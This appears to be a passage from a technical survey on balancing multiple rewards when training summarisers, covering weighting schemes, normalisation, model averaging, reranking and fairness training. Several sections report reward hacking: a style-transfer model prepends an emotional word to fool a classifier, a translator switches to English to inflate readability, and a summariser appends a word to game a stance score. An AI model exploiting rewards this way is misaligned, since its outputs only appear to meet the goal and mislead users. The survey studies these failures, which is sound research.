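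Lu and Jiang tested nine methods of combining objectives by training small language models to solve maths problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The methods included the weighted sum and four that work on gradients, but not PCGrad. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, one method failed to learn at all, and the other eight improved brevity and clarity while accuracy fell from its peak. With Qwen3-1.7B and the same training, only the weighted sum showed this pattern, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Accuracy also suffered when the gradients did not strongly conflict, so removing conflicts would not have been enough to protect it.

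The COVER method starts from a weighted sum and raises a reward's weight only when that reward's covariance with the training signal falls below a target. On one set of maths problems, COVER raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.358 to 0.435, but this was still 0.101 below its peak.

More complex ways of summing rewards do not always improve results on new problems. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts for correlations between rewards. With four rewards, this method had the best training scores, but its accuracy on held-out problems was about 0.49, compared with 0.52 for ordinary GRPO.

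A combination rule also can't correct a fault that none of the scores detect. Liu, Neubig and Wieting (2020), in *On Learning Text Style Transfer with Direct Rewards*, used a weighted sum of rewards to train a model to reverse the sentiment of reviews. A version trained without the fluency and naturalness rewards learned to put a strongly emotional word at the beginning and leave the rest almost unchanged. The classifier accepted 95.2% of this version's output, but only 58.4% when the first word was removed.

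A fluency reward based on perplexity was not sensitive enough to prevent this. Liu, Neubig and Wieting added a network trained to tell the model's sentences from real ones. Removing the first word then lowered the acceptance rate only from 94.2% to 88.2%. Multiplying the original scores or taking the lowest would not have solved the problem, because the altered sentences scored well on style and content and their perplexity barely changed.

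## What do the weights control?

In Lei and colleagues' combined reward, stance has a weight of 1.0, content 0.5 and fluency 0.2. A reward's effect on training depends on both its weight and how much its scores differ between summaries, because the policy learns only from those differences. Stance may therefore not be twice as important as content, even though its weight is twice as large. If every summary of a product has a fluency score of 0.98, the fluency reward adds the same amount to every total and has no effect on which summaries become more likely, however large its weight.

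### Weight times spread

A reward's pull on training is its weight multiplied by its spread, the standard deviation of its scores across the summaries that the policy would write for one source. With Lei and colleagues' weights and some invented spreads, the pulls would be:

| Reward | Weight | Spread | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.150 |
| Content | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Fluency | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.004 |

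Stance has six times the influence of content and almost forty times that of fluency. The small spread in fluency scores is realistic, because a model trained on human summaries mostly writes grammatical text and scores close to the maximum of 1. This may be why adding the fluency reward changed so little in Lei and colleagues' experiment.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved a general version of this for GRPO with large groups. Let $u_k$ be the pull of reward $k$, $\rho_{kj}$ the correlation between scores $k$ and $j$, and $u$ the standard deviation of the weighted total. The correlation between a score and the advantage is then

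$$\text{Corr}(r_k, \hat A) = \frac{u_k + \sum_{j\neq k}\rho_{kj}\,u_j}{u}.$$

If the three scores in the table are uncorrelated, this gives 0.99 for stance, 0.16 for content and 0.03 for fluency, so the advantage depends almost entirely on the stance score.

If two scores are negatively correlated, training can lower one of them even though its reward has a positive weight. Suppose the correlation between content and stance is −0.3. The numerator for content becomes $0.025 - 0.3 \times 0.15 = -0.020$, so summaries with better content tend to become less likely. Content would need a weight of more than 0.9 to prevent this.

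Pulls also change during training. If the policy starts to write broken sentences in half of its summaries, and those score 0.1 for fluency while the rest score 0.9, the spread of the fluency scores grows to 0.4 and the pull of the fluency reward to 0.08. A fluency reward that has almost no effect at first can therefore still discourage broken sentences later. It stops working if every summary is equally broken, because the scores no longer differ.

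Song and colleagues trained a summariser on four equally weighted scores. On news articles, fluency and relevance improved early while consistency with the source lagged, but by the end consistency had risen as much as relevance.

The imbalance can do much more damage. Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with two rewards that they simply added. One was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and the other was a readability score for Japanese. The readability scores varied more. GPT-4o-mini then compared each trained model's translations with those of the untrained model:

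| Model | Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Separate normalisation | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Separate normalisation | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

With GRPO, Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. One of its "translations" was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy. Because BLEURT gave the English text a fairly high score, the loss in accuracy reward did not outweigh the gain in readability reward.

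Separate normalisation, which puts both scores on the same scale before adding them, prevented this. The reason for the judge's strong preference for the results is less clear. Qwen's two scores hardly changed, yet the judge preferred its new translations 88.8% of the time, so the judge must have responded to something that neither score measures.

### Normalising each reward separately

Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, doesn't correct the imbalance, because it divides every reward by the same number. It also discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows this with groups of two summaries and two yes-or-no rewards. The totals are 0 and 1 in a group where the better summary passed one test, and 0 and 2 in a group where it passed both. GRPO's advantages are −1 and 1 in both groups.

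Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward within the group before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\mu_k}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of score $k$ in the group. The advantages are still −1 and 1 for the first group but become −2 and 2 for the second. Ichihara and colleagues had used the same formula. GDPO adds a final normalisation across the whole batch of sources, which keeps the updates from growing as the number of rewards increases.

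Another example in the GDPO paper doesn't work. Liu and colleagues write that three outputs with equal totals can still get different advantages if they score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. But the normalised scores are 0.71, 0.71 and −1.41 on the first reward and −0.71, −0.71 and 1.41 on the second. With equal weights, the two scores for each output sum to zero, so all three outputs get the same advantage.

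Exact ties like these mostly arise with yes-or-no rewards. For stance, content and fluency, which can take any value in a range, the main benefit of normalising is that it gives every score a spread of 1. Weights of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2 then give the rewards influence in the same proportions. Normalising changes little if the scores already have similar spreads. For summaries A, B and C in the previous section, normalising the scores separately leaves A first and B last, as with the ordinary equal-weight sum.

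Normalisation also magnifies noise. Suppose four summaries have fluency scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99, differences that probably no reader would notice. The normalised scores are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. With a weight of 0.2, the gap between the best and worst summary grows from 0.004 to 0.57, so the policy may start to learn the classifier's quirks. One solution is to treat spreads below the classifier's margin of error as zero.

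Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tasks other than summarisation. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, GDPO raised average accuracy from GRPO's 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%. GRPO without its division by the standard deviation reached 29.3% accuracy and produced no correctly formatted outputs.

They also trained a small reasoning model to solve maths problems in no more than 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a set of competition problems, it solved 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO. Before this training, the model solved 29.8%, but 92% of its answers exceeded the limit, compared with 6.5% after GDPO.

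### When changing a weight does little

Even with GDPO, adjusting the weights did not reliably change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model and lowered the weight on the length reward from 1.0 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The share of overlong answers to AIME problems changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly increased only at 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model continued to satisfy the length reward even when its weight was halved.

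A conditional reward, which gave the model the length reward only if its answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weight on the conditional reward also had a steadier effect on length.

A summariser could likewise get its stance reward only if the reviews support every statement in the summary. However, Liu and colleagues' formula replaces a withheld reward with zero, which is the highest possible value of Lei and colleagues' stance reward, so summaries with invented complaints would get the maximum stance reward. Using 1 minus the polarity distance as the stance reward avoids this.

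### Correcting for correlation

Rewards that measure nearly the same thing can also distort training. For example, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 usually rise and fall together, so adding both counts much of the same evidence twice. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the ordinary weighted sum but divide it by a number based on correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{\sum_k (r_{k,i}-\mu_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\rho_{kl}}},$$

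where each $r_k$ already includes its weight. GRPO's own denominator is the square root of the sum of all the covariances, so a reward with a large scale dominates it. With correlations, every reward that varies counts equally in the denominator. If two rewards are perfectly correlated the denominator is 2, and if they are uncorrelated it is 1.41.

After training on programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of held-out problems, compared with 15.8% after GRPO and 16.2% after GDPO. Hu and colleagues also report improvements in tool use and in agents' resistance to malicious instructions, but they did not test summarisation.

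However, CorrGRPO doesn't change the balance between rewards for any one source, because it multiplies all the advantages in a group by the same positive number, as Hu and colleagues show in an appendix. The stance score would still have forty times as much influence as fluency. CorrGRPO changes only the size of each group's update, and therefore the group's influence relative to other groups and to the KL penalty.

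This side effect could matter for polarity calibration. With the pulls in the first table and uncorrelated scores, GRPO's denominator is 0.15 and CorrGRPO's is 1.73, so CorrGRPO's advantages are about eleven times smaller, while the KL penalty is unchanged. Without a lower $\beta$, the policy will stay much closer to the imitation-trained summariser and its bias towards praise.

### Reducing the weight of saturated rewards

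A reward is saturated when its average is close to its maximum and little improvement is left. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, normalise each reward separately, as GDPO does, and then lower the weights of saturated rewards:

$$\tilde w_k = w_k\,(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\bar r_k - r_k^{\min}}{r_k^{\max}-r_k^{\min}}.$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average score in the current batch, and $s_k$ measures how far that average has moved from the minimum to the maximum. A larger $\gamma$ makes the correction stronger, and $\gamma = 0$ gives GDPO.

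On maths problems, this method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run. It also produced more overlong answers in 10 of them, though never more than 1.7%. In a separate test with two or three runs per method, it solved 49.9% of problems, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 33.2% for GRPO, but its answers were 76% longer than GDPO's. Wang and colleagues tested the method on maths and programming only.

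For summaries, the correction depends heavily on what counts as the maximum. The imitation-trained model's average polarity distance of 0.18 puts its stance reward 82% of the way up its range. Suppose its average similarity score is 0.60 and its average fluency score 0.95. With $\gamma = 1$, the weights become:

| Reward | Original weight | Saturation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
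| Content | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Fluency | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.01 |

Content now has more weight than stance because its average is furthest from the maximum. But that average, 0.6, may already be close to the best similarity score a short summary can get, in which case training would concentrate on an improvement that isn't possible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in general terms. One remedy would be to use the average score of human-written summaries as the maximum and cap any score above it.

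None of these three methods has results on summarisation, but *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* uses a simpler correction for scale. It sets each reward's weight to 1 divided by that reward's standard deviation, measured once on about 5% of the training data. It then doubles the weight of the topic reward relative to the length reward, a factor chosen on held-out data.

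On news articles, the trained model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 39.62 on ROUGE-1, up from 27.22 before training and above the 37.09 of an untrained model fourteen times its size. The experiment didn't test other weights, so it can't show how much the correction helped. The standard deviation seems to cover summaries of different sources. If some topics are easier to match than others, it will overstate the spread among summaries of the same source, and the resulting weight will be too small.

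### What combinations are possible?

Adjusting the weights only changes which of the results a policy can produce is selected. The best of these results form the Pareto front, where no score can improve without another getting worse. If two summarisers preserve content equally well but one matches stance better, the other is not on the front, and users have no good reason to choose it.

A weighted sum can miss points on the Pareto front, because a compromise may not score highest under any weights. Suppose a policy can write only three summaries of a source, with stance and content scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). All three are on the front, but no weights give the balanced summary the highest total.

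A policy that writes each extreme summary half the time averages 0.5 on both scores, higher than the balanced summary on each. But each reader sees only one summary, and it will have either the right tone and none of the content or the reverse. Test-set averages don't show this unless each summary's two scores are multiplied before averaging, which gives the balanced summary 0.20 and both extremes zero.

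Another safeguard is to report the share of outputs that are good on every score. Upadhyay, Sudhakar and Maheswaran (2022) did this for style transfer in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Controlled Text Generation*, counting an output as a success only if human raters gave it at least 4 out of 5 each for style, content and fluency.

### Which conflicts would remain with perfect scorers?

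Some conflicts between rewards come from the task, and others arise because a scorer measures the wrong thing. Changing the weights is a reasonable response to the first kind, but the second calls for a better scorer.

Stance and content conflict when space is short. Suppose a summary can have only three short sentences, and 60% of reviewers say the boots are comfortable, 50% that they keep feet dry, 40% that they have good arch support and 30% that they cause blisters. The three most common points are all praise. If praise scores 0.95, complaints score 0.05 and the reviews average 0.68, a summary of those three points has a polarity distance of 0.27. Replacing arch support with blisters reduces the distance to 0.03, but leaves out a point that more customers made.

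No scorer can remove that conflict, but a fourth sentence can. Including all four points gives an average of 0.725 and a distance of about 0.05. Length limits therefore affect the balance between stance and content as much as the weights do. Song and colleagues used a length reward that compares how strongly a summary shortens its source with how strongly human writers do on average. Its value is

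$$\frac{1}{1+(x/16)^2},$$

where $x$ is the difference between the two compression ratios. If people typically shorten articles to a fifteenth of their length and the model shortens one to a thirty-first, $x$ is 16 and the reward is 0.5. A reward like this would keep a summariser from earning a better polarity score by deleting praise until only one compliment and one complaint remain.

Scorers can also exaggerate this conflict, as ROUGE does when it gives a lower score to a summary for matching the customers instead of the professional reviewer. Repeating Lei and colleagues' stance-only training with longer summaries would help show how much of its four-point drop in ROUGE-1 came from limited space, since the drop should shrink if space was the problem.

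Content and fluency hardly conflict in principle, since a good writer can state any fact in a proper sentence. Length limits are again the exception, because a fragment such as "Waterproof and breathable." uses fewer words than a full sentence. In practice, most of the conflict comes from scorers that reward copied text whether or not it forms sentences, as ROUGE did in Paulus and colleagues' experiment. Upadhyay and colleagues added a separate fluency reward for this reason, citing earlier evidence that overlap scores don't track human ratings of fluency.

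Faithfulness scorers favour copied text too, as Pham and colleagues showed for question answering. The topic-guided study reports a similar problem on news, where an entailment-based score was sometimes higher for summaries that closely followed the source's first paragraph than for human-written ones. Such copies are fluent but miss most of what the other articles say, so a fluency reward would not discourage them. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes its own summarisers, trained on human judgements, as "smart copiers".

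Stance and fluency also have little reason to conflict, because complaints can be as well written as praise. But a summariser can easily change a stance classifier's score by adding a word or phrase, for example by turning "Comfortable, waterproof boots" into "Comfortable, waterproof boots, disappointing". If the classifier responds to the last word, the summary earns a better stance reward but becomes awkward and vague.

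An experiment in the same 2019 paper provides early evidence of this conflict. It trained a small language model to continue texts in a positive tone, with rewards from a classifier trained on reviews. As the policy moved further from the original model, its reward rose and its text became less natural. People preferred the output of a model trained on human judgements of sentiment, which suggests that the classifier was part of the problem.

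Upadhyay and colleagues reduced this kind of interference by scoring individual words. Their system uses a style classifier to identify the words that carry the style. Only these words get the style reward, and only the others get the content reward. Replacing "bland" with "delicious" therefore doesn't reduce the content reward, even though the original sentence doesn't contain "delicious". All words get a fluency reward, equal to the probability that a language model gives them.

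In human ratings, this method improved overall quality by 22% compared with a system that spreads a whole-sentence reward over the words. However, the method depends on style being separate from content. Review summaries often mix the two, as when the word "blisters" both states a fact about the boots and expresses a complaint.

### Choosing the weights in advance

The simplest method is to set the weights by hand. Upadhyay and colleagues chose 2.0 for style, 1.0 for content and 0.5 for fluency. Their style reward runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and their content reward from −1 to 1, so after weighting both run from −1 to 1. Weights from one paper can therefore guide the choice for another system only if the scores have similar ranges and spreads.

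Human ratings can also determine the weights. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models (2019)* combines ROUGE-L with two scores based on question answering. One version of the summariser uses weights fitted to human judgements, and another gives all three scores a weight of 1. For polarity calibration, readers could rate a few hundred summaries for overall quality, and a regression could estimate how much each score contributes. The fitted weights would apply only to the kind of summaries that the readers saw. If those summaries were all grammatical, the regression would give fluency no weight.

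A third option is a validation sweep, which trains a model for each of several weight settings and compares the results on held-out sources. This can take a lot of compute, because three weights that add up to 1 have 66 possible combinations in steps of 0.1. The sweep also needs an outside measure of quality, such as human ratings, because comparing the models by a weighted sum of their rewards would still require choosing the weights for that sum.

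Constraints replace weights with limits that are easier to justify. For example, training could maximise content while keeping the average polarity distance, $\bar d$, at or below 0.10. The reward becomes the content score minus $\lambda$ times the polarity distance, and the multiplier $\lambda$ adjusts itself after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar d - 0.10)\big).$$

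If the average distance is 0.18 and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5, $\lambda$ rises by 0.04. Once the distance drops below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again and the content reward regains influence. Hu and colleagues describe Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that uses such multipliers to make a model helpful while keeping it within safety limits.

An adaptive multiplier compensates for the scale and spread of the stance score, but the limit has to be achievable. If the policy can't reach 0.10, $\lambda$ keeps growing until content hardly matters. A limit on the average also allows large individual errors. A policy would satisfy it if half its summaries had no stance error and the other half had an error of 0.20.

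### Choosing the weights after training

All these methods fix the balance before anyone uses the summariser. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, postpone the choice. They start from one model and train a separate copy on each reward. They then average the copies' parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\theta_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ are the parameters of the copy trained on reward $k$ and the mixing weights $\lambda_k$ add up to 1. A user can change the balance by changing the mixture, without any further training. Three rewards need three training runs instead of 66.

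Rame and colleagues argue that averaging two copies of a neural network gives a working model because the copies share a starting point and stay close to it. They tested the method on summaries of news articles and Reddit posts, using LLaMA-7B with one reward for completeness and another for factual accuracy. The averaged models scored better than a straight line between the two copies' scores would predict.

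They also compared the mixtures with models trained separately on different weighted sums. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news, the area was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186, respectively. The mixtures, which take less compute, were therefore slightly worse on news and about equal on Reddit posts.

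Stance and fluency might suit this method less well than completeness and accuracy. A copy trained only on fluency could learn to write "These are good boots" for every product, and one trained only on stance could write anything that gets the right stance score. Averaging may fail if the copies drift too far apart, so each would probably need a KL penalty or a small share of the other rewards.

A single model can also take the weights as an input. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes methods that state the weights in the prompt from those that feed them into the network's parameters. *Conditional Language Policy* (Wang, Kidambi and colleagues, 2024) uses the second approach. Its single model gave better combinations of scores than earlier methods on two summarisation datasets. *One Model for All* trains a model in a similar way to follow each user's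 stated preferences.

A validation sweep would take much less compute with a steerable model, because researchers could generate summaries at all 66 settings from one model and ask readers which they prefer. Readers would find a stance weight confusing as a control, though. Raising it makes a summary follow the reviews' average polarity more closely, with worse content or fluency, but doesn't make the summary more positive or more critical.

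## Can balanced summaries be had without this training?

A user can ask a language model for a balanced summary, or have it write several and keep the best one. Developers can also train a model on pairs of fairer and less fair summaries, or balance the opinions in its training data. These methods avoid adding up stance, content and fluency rewards during training, but each has drawbacks.

### How balanced are language models by default?

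Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, gave 13 open models a plain instruction to summarise several news articles, with no mention of balance. The models belonged to the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and had between 1 and 72 billion parameters. The test covered 181 events, each with at least one article from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet. There were five measures:

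- Neutral tone is the share of sentences with neutral sentiment.
- The equality gap relies on a classifier that labels each sentence left, centre or right. It is the difference between the largest and smallest shares.
- Ratio distance is the earth mover's distance between the political mix of the summary and that of the articles.
- Names covered is the share of the people, organisations and other names in the articles that the summary mentions.
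- Name sentiment compares the attitudes of the summary and the articles towards the two most frequent names.

The first and fourth measures should be high and the others low. These are the results for a mid-sized model and the largest one in each family:

| Model | Neutral tone | Equality gap | Ratio distance | Names covered | Name sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 48.9% | 0.481 | 0.540 | 10.3% | 0.287 |
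| Gemma 3 27B | 45.2% | 0.578 | 0.517 | 9.1% | 0.296 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.1% | 0.590 | 0.413 | 8.2% | 0.287 |
| Llama 3 70B | 41.7% | 0.613 | 0.420 | 6.7% | 0.309 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.1% | 0.553 | 0.470 | 9.3% | 0.282 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 53.3% | 0.496 | 0.589 | 8.0% | 0.297 |

The results suggest that extra size doesn't reliably make a model fairer. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi go further, concluding that mid-sized models are consistently fairer than larger ones. Llama 3 8B beats the 70B version on all five measures, but the results for the other families are less clear. Gemma 3 12B has the worst ratio distance in its family, and Qwen2.5 72B has the best equality gap and the most neutral tone in its family.

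The two models with the smallest equality gaps also have the largest ratio distances, which the researchers regard as a natural trade-off between equal and proportional space. But 75 of the 181 events have exactly three articles, one from each side, so equal and proportional space are the same for those events. Part of the conflict probably comes from the measurements, because the equality gap uses a label for each sentence, while the ratio distance uses the classifier's confidence about the whole summary.

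When the sources contained equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, the centre's share of the summaries was only 4% to 22%. Gemma 3 27B leaned furthest right, with 66% right and 25% left. Qwen2.5 1.5B leaned furthest left, with 54% left and 39% right.

These figures depend heavily on the classifier, a BERT model trained on the articles that Baly and colleagues collected. In their tests, BERT did badly on outlets that weren't in its training data. The articles' political mix comes from publisher labels and the summary's mix comes from the classifier, so the classifier's errors affect only the summary's mix and can't cancel out. The classifier's labels for sentences from the source articles would be a better baseline than one third each. Chance also widens the equality gap. If a summary had 12 sentences, each equally likely to be left, centre or right, the gap would still average about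 0.28.

Article order made no significant difference in any of 195 tests, although DeYoung had found earlier summarisers too sensitive to it. But these tests compared averages over many events, so individual summaries may still have changed.

All 13 models are open, and none is among today's strongest. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) reports low fairness in human-written summaries as well as in those of nine models, so imitating people more closely would not necessarily make a model's summaries fairer.

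### Asking for balance

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi also tried four prompts meant to reduce bias. One told the model to avoid political bias, one gave it the role of an unbiased summariser, one set out guidelines for covering several viewpoints, and one supplied each publisher's name and leaning. The guidelines gave the most consistent improvement. Name sentiment barely changed under any prompt, and the share of names covered fell in all three families.

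The prompt that included publishers' leanings produced the most neutral tone but also the largest reported drop in ROUGE, measured against the source articles. That drop is hard to trust because ROUGE-1 fell by exactly 0.038 for seven of the Llama and Qwen models under each of four article orders. Separate measurements of randomly sampled summaries would not normally agree 28 times to the third decimal place.

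Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025), in *REFER*, used a more specific request, telling models to count the positive and negative reviews and then write a summary that reflected those numbers. They tested five models on 900 sets of eight Amazon reviews and 900 sets of 30 political tweets. A third of the sets were evenly split, and the rest were split 75 to 25 in one direction or the other. Of their four measures, the one closest to polarity distance compares the mix of opinions in the summary's sentences with the mix in the source, and a score of 0 means a perfect match.

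On reviews, adding the count to a plain prompt lowered this mismatch from 30.8 to 27.3 for GPT-4o-mini. It raised the mismatch from 28.4 to 29.5 for GPT-4o and from 28.0 to 33.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. (The caption to these results describes increases as improvements, but the discussion makes sense only the other way round.)

Counting usually worked better with an instruction to think step by step. With the instruction added, GPT-4o-mini's mismatch on reviews fell from 30.2 to 25.9. Llama 3.1 70B's mismatch fell from 38.4 to 33.0 on tweets but rose by 1.0 on reviews. In one example, the 8B model skipped the counting. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) also notes that smaller models may struggle with this step.

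The fairest summaries came from a prompt that stated the true counts, which suggests that the models were better at using the counts than at working them out. A shopping site already has star ratings, so its software could add the counts to the prompt with almost no extra work. For text without ratings, a polarity classifier could supply the counts.

However, prompts about proportion can make summaries less fluent and less factual. Li and colleagues tested a prompt from *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* that bases the summary on the mix of opinions in the sources. It improved the average Equal Coverage score of all three models they tried. But a judge model preferred ordinary summaries to these. With Gemma 2, the ordinary summaries led by 43 percentage points on fluency and 51 on factuality. With Mistral, they led by less than 1 point on fluency and by 6 on factuality.

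A program can also improve the prompt step by step. In *Iteratively Calibrating Prompts for Unsupervised Diverse Opinion Summarization* (2024), Wang, Sun and colleagues had the open model Vicuna-7B summarise about 30 tweets and then check which tweets supported each sentence. A summary scores well if many tweets support at least one of its sentences and if different tweets support different sentences. The program puts the most useful sentences into the next prompt as guidance, for up to four rounds.

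This method beat GPT-4 on overlap with expert-written summaries, but a three-sentence summary of 30 tweets needs 90 checks per round, or 360 over four rounds. To save computation, the program drops any sentence that fewer than 30% of the tweets support, so the guidance can't include the opinion of a small minority.

### Writing several summaries and keeping the best

Reranking means sampling several summaries from a model and keeping the one with the highest score. The scores can be the same as the rewards used in reinforcement learning, so it matters which scores lead to good choices.

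Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) tested this in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, using summaries of one political side's case, such as the left's view of a governor. People marked the main points in 50 articles. The researchers then built 370 summaries with different numbers of correct points. Some also included points that contradicted the article or came from the other side. The researchers therefore knew each summary's coverage (the share of the main points it included) and its faithfulness (the share of its points that were correct).

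The table shows how well some of the automatic scores matched these known values. The last column shows how often the better of two summaries of the same article received the better score, where guessing would give 50%.

| Automatic score | Quality | Correlation | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | Coverage | 0.47 | 78.0% |
| BERTScore recall | Coverage | 0.53 | 81.5% |
| Language model as judge | Coverage | 0.71 | 73.9% |
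| BERTScore precision | Faithfulness | 0.37 | 65.5% |
| SummaC, based on entailment | Faithfulness | −0.02 | 31.5% |
| AlignScore, a trained consistency checker | Faithfulness | 0.65 | 77.3% |
| Language model as judge | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 53.7% |

Ri and colleagues conclude that scores based on language models are more reliable than ROUGE and BERTScore. The correlations support this, but reranking depends on choosing between summaries of the same source. ROUGE and BERTScore did this better than the judge for coverage, and the judge was barely better than guessing for faithfulness. One likely reason is that the judge gives whole-number scores from 1 to 5, so many summaries tie. SummaC's failure is a reason for caution about entailment rewards, although MiniCheck, another entailment-based checker, chose correctly 74.7% of the time.

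For the reranking itself, Llama 3.1 8B wrote nine summaries of each source, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged their coverage and faithfulness. In a further experiment, the researchers used higher- and lower-scoring summaries as preference pairs and trained Llama on them with DPO. Human readers then checked the results point by point:

| Method | Coverage | Faithfulness | Points included | Points omitted | Unsupported points |
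|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One summary, plain prompt | 0.347 | 0.642 | 1.34 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| Best of nine | 0.410 | 0.673 | 1.54 | 2.88 | 0.74 |
| DPO on reranked summaries | 0.437 | 0.724 | 1.72 | 2.50 | 0.62 |

Reranking summaries helped, and training on the reranked summaries helped more. Having the model criticise and revise its own summary, or having several copies of it debate, gave smaller gains in coverage and almost none in faithfulness. Even the best method left out more than half of the main points.

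None of these scores measures the balance between sides, because each summary presents only one side. A site could print a summary of each side's case next to each other, which would give the sides equal space regardless of how much support each has. The reranker would also need a stance score to make a single summary cover the sides in proportion to their support.

Reranking can only choose from the summaries the model writes. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a summariser mentions blisters from the boots in 10% of its summaries. The chance that at least one of nine samples mentions them is $1-0.9^9$, or 61%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 29 samples.

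The same limit provides some protection against bad scorers. Choosing from nine samples makes any particular summary at most nine times as likely as it would be with one sample. If the model writes a summary that the polarity classifier wrongly scores highly once in 10,000 attempts, reranking will select it at most nine times in 10,000, whereas reinforcement learning could make it the usual output. The scorer's mistakes still affect reranking, as Pombal and colleagues found for translation.

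### Training on pairs that differ in fairness

Li and colleagues' FairPO creates fairer and less fair summaries by leaving out a tenth of the documents from one group, then pairs the fairer summaries, as preferred examples, with the less fair ones, as rejected examples.

FairPO is also meant to correct a consistent lean across many summaries, which Coverage Parity measures. If half of a model's summaries favour praise and the other half favour complaints by the same amount, the errors cancel and Coverage Parity is perfect, although each summary is unfair. The errors do not cancel if every summary favours praise. A consistent lean differs from unfairness in individual summaries in the same way that the mean of the polarity error differs from its variance.

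To reduce a consistent lean, FairPO gives winners and losers separate weights in the DPO update. For one group, such as the negative reviews, a winner's weight is

$$w = \frac{2}{1+(O/U)^{C/\tau}}.$$

Here $O$ and $U$ measure how much recent summaries over- and under-represented the group, $C$ is positive if the winner favours the group and negative if it neglects it, and $\tau$ controls the strength of the correction. If $\tau = 1$ and under-representation has been twice as large as over-representation, so that $O/U = 0.5$, a winner with $C = 1$ gets a weight of 1.33 and one with $C = -1$ gets 0.67. The final weight is the average over all groups.

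The next table gives Equal Coverage (EC) and Coverage Parity (CP) scores, averaged over product reviews and two sets of tweets. Lower scores are fairer. For ordinary DPO, each training pair consisted of the fairest and least fair of three normally sampled summaries.

| Method | Llama 3.1 EC | Llama 3.1 CP | Mistral EC | Mistral CP | Gemma 2 EC | Gemma 2 CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.14 | 1.30 | 5.12 | 1.57 | 5.11 | 1.35 |
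| Prompt about proportions | 4.80 | 0.79 | 4.68 | 0.88 | 4.78 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary DPO | 4.72 | 0.94 | 4.39 | 1.03 | 4.46 | 0.62 |
| FairPO | 4.53 | 0.50 | 4.04 | 0.43 | 4.15 | 0.46 |

Ordinary DPO achieved about two thirds of FairPO's improvement in Equal Coverage for each model, so most of that benefit came from choosing the preferred summaries by fairness. FairPO's advantage was larger on Coverage Parity. In 30 comparisons on product reviews, human raters found FairPO's summary fairer 18 times and ordinary DPO's 9 times. The raters' instructions were based on coverage, which suits both methods, but their ratings give little evidence about proportion.

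The judge model slightly preferred FairPO's summaries to the original models' on fluency, relevance and factuality, so fairness did not visibly reduce quality. But FairPO chooses the winner of each pair by Equal Coverage alone, so a winner could be less accurate than the loser, as with the reversed scores that Liu and May found. Developers could drop such pairs or choose winners by a combined score, but they would then have to decide again how to weight the parts of that score.

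Which method scores best also depends on the entailment model used to compute Equal Coverage. When Li and colleagues introduced the measure, they acknowledged that they couldn't test that model's accuracy on reviews or tweets because they knew of no suitable labelled data.

### Balancing the training data

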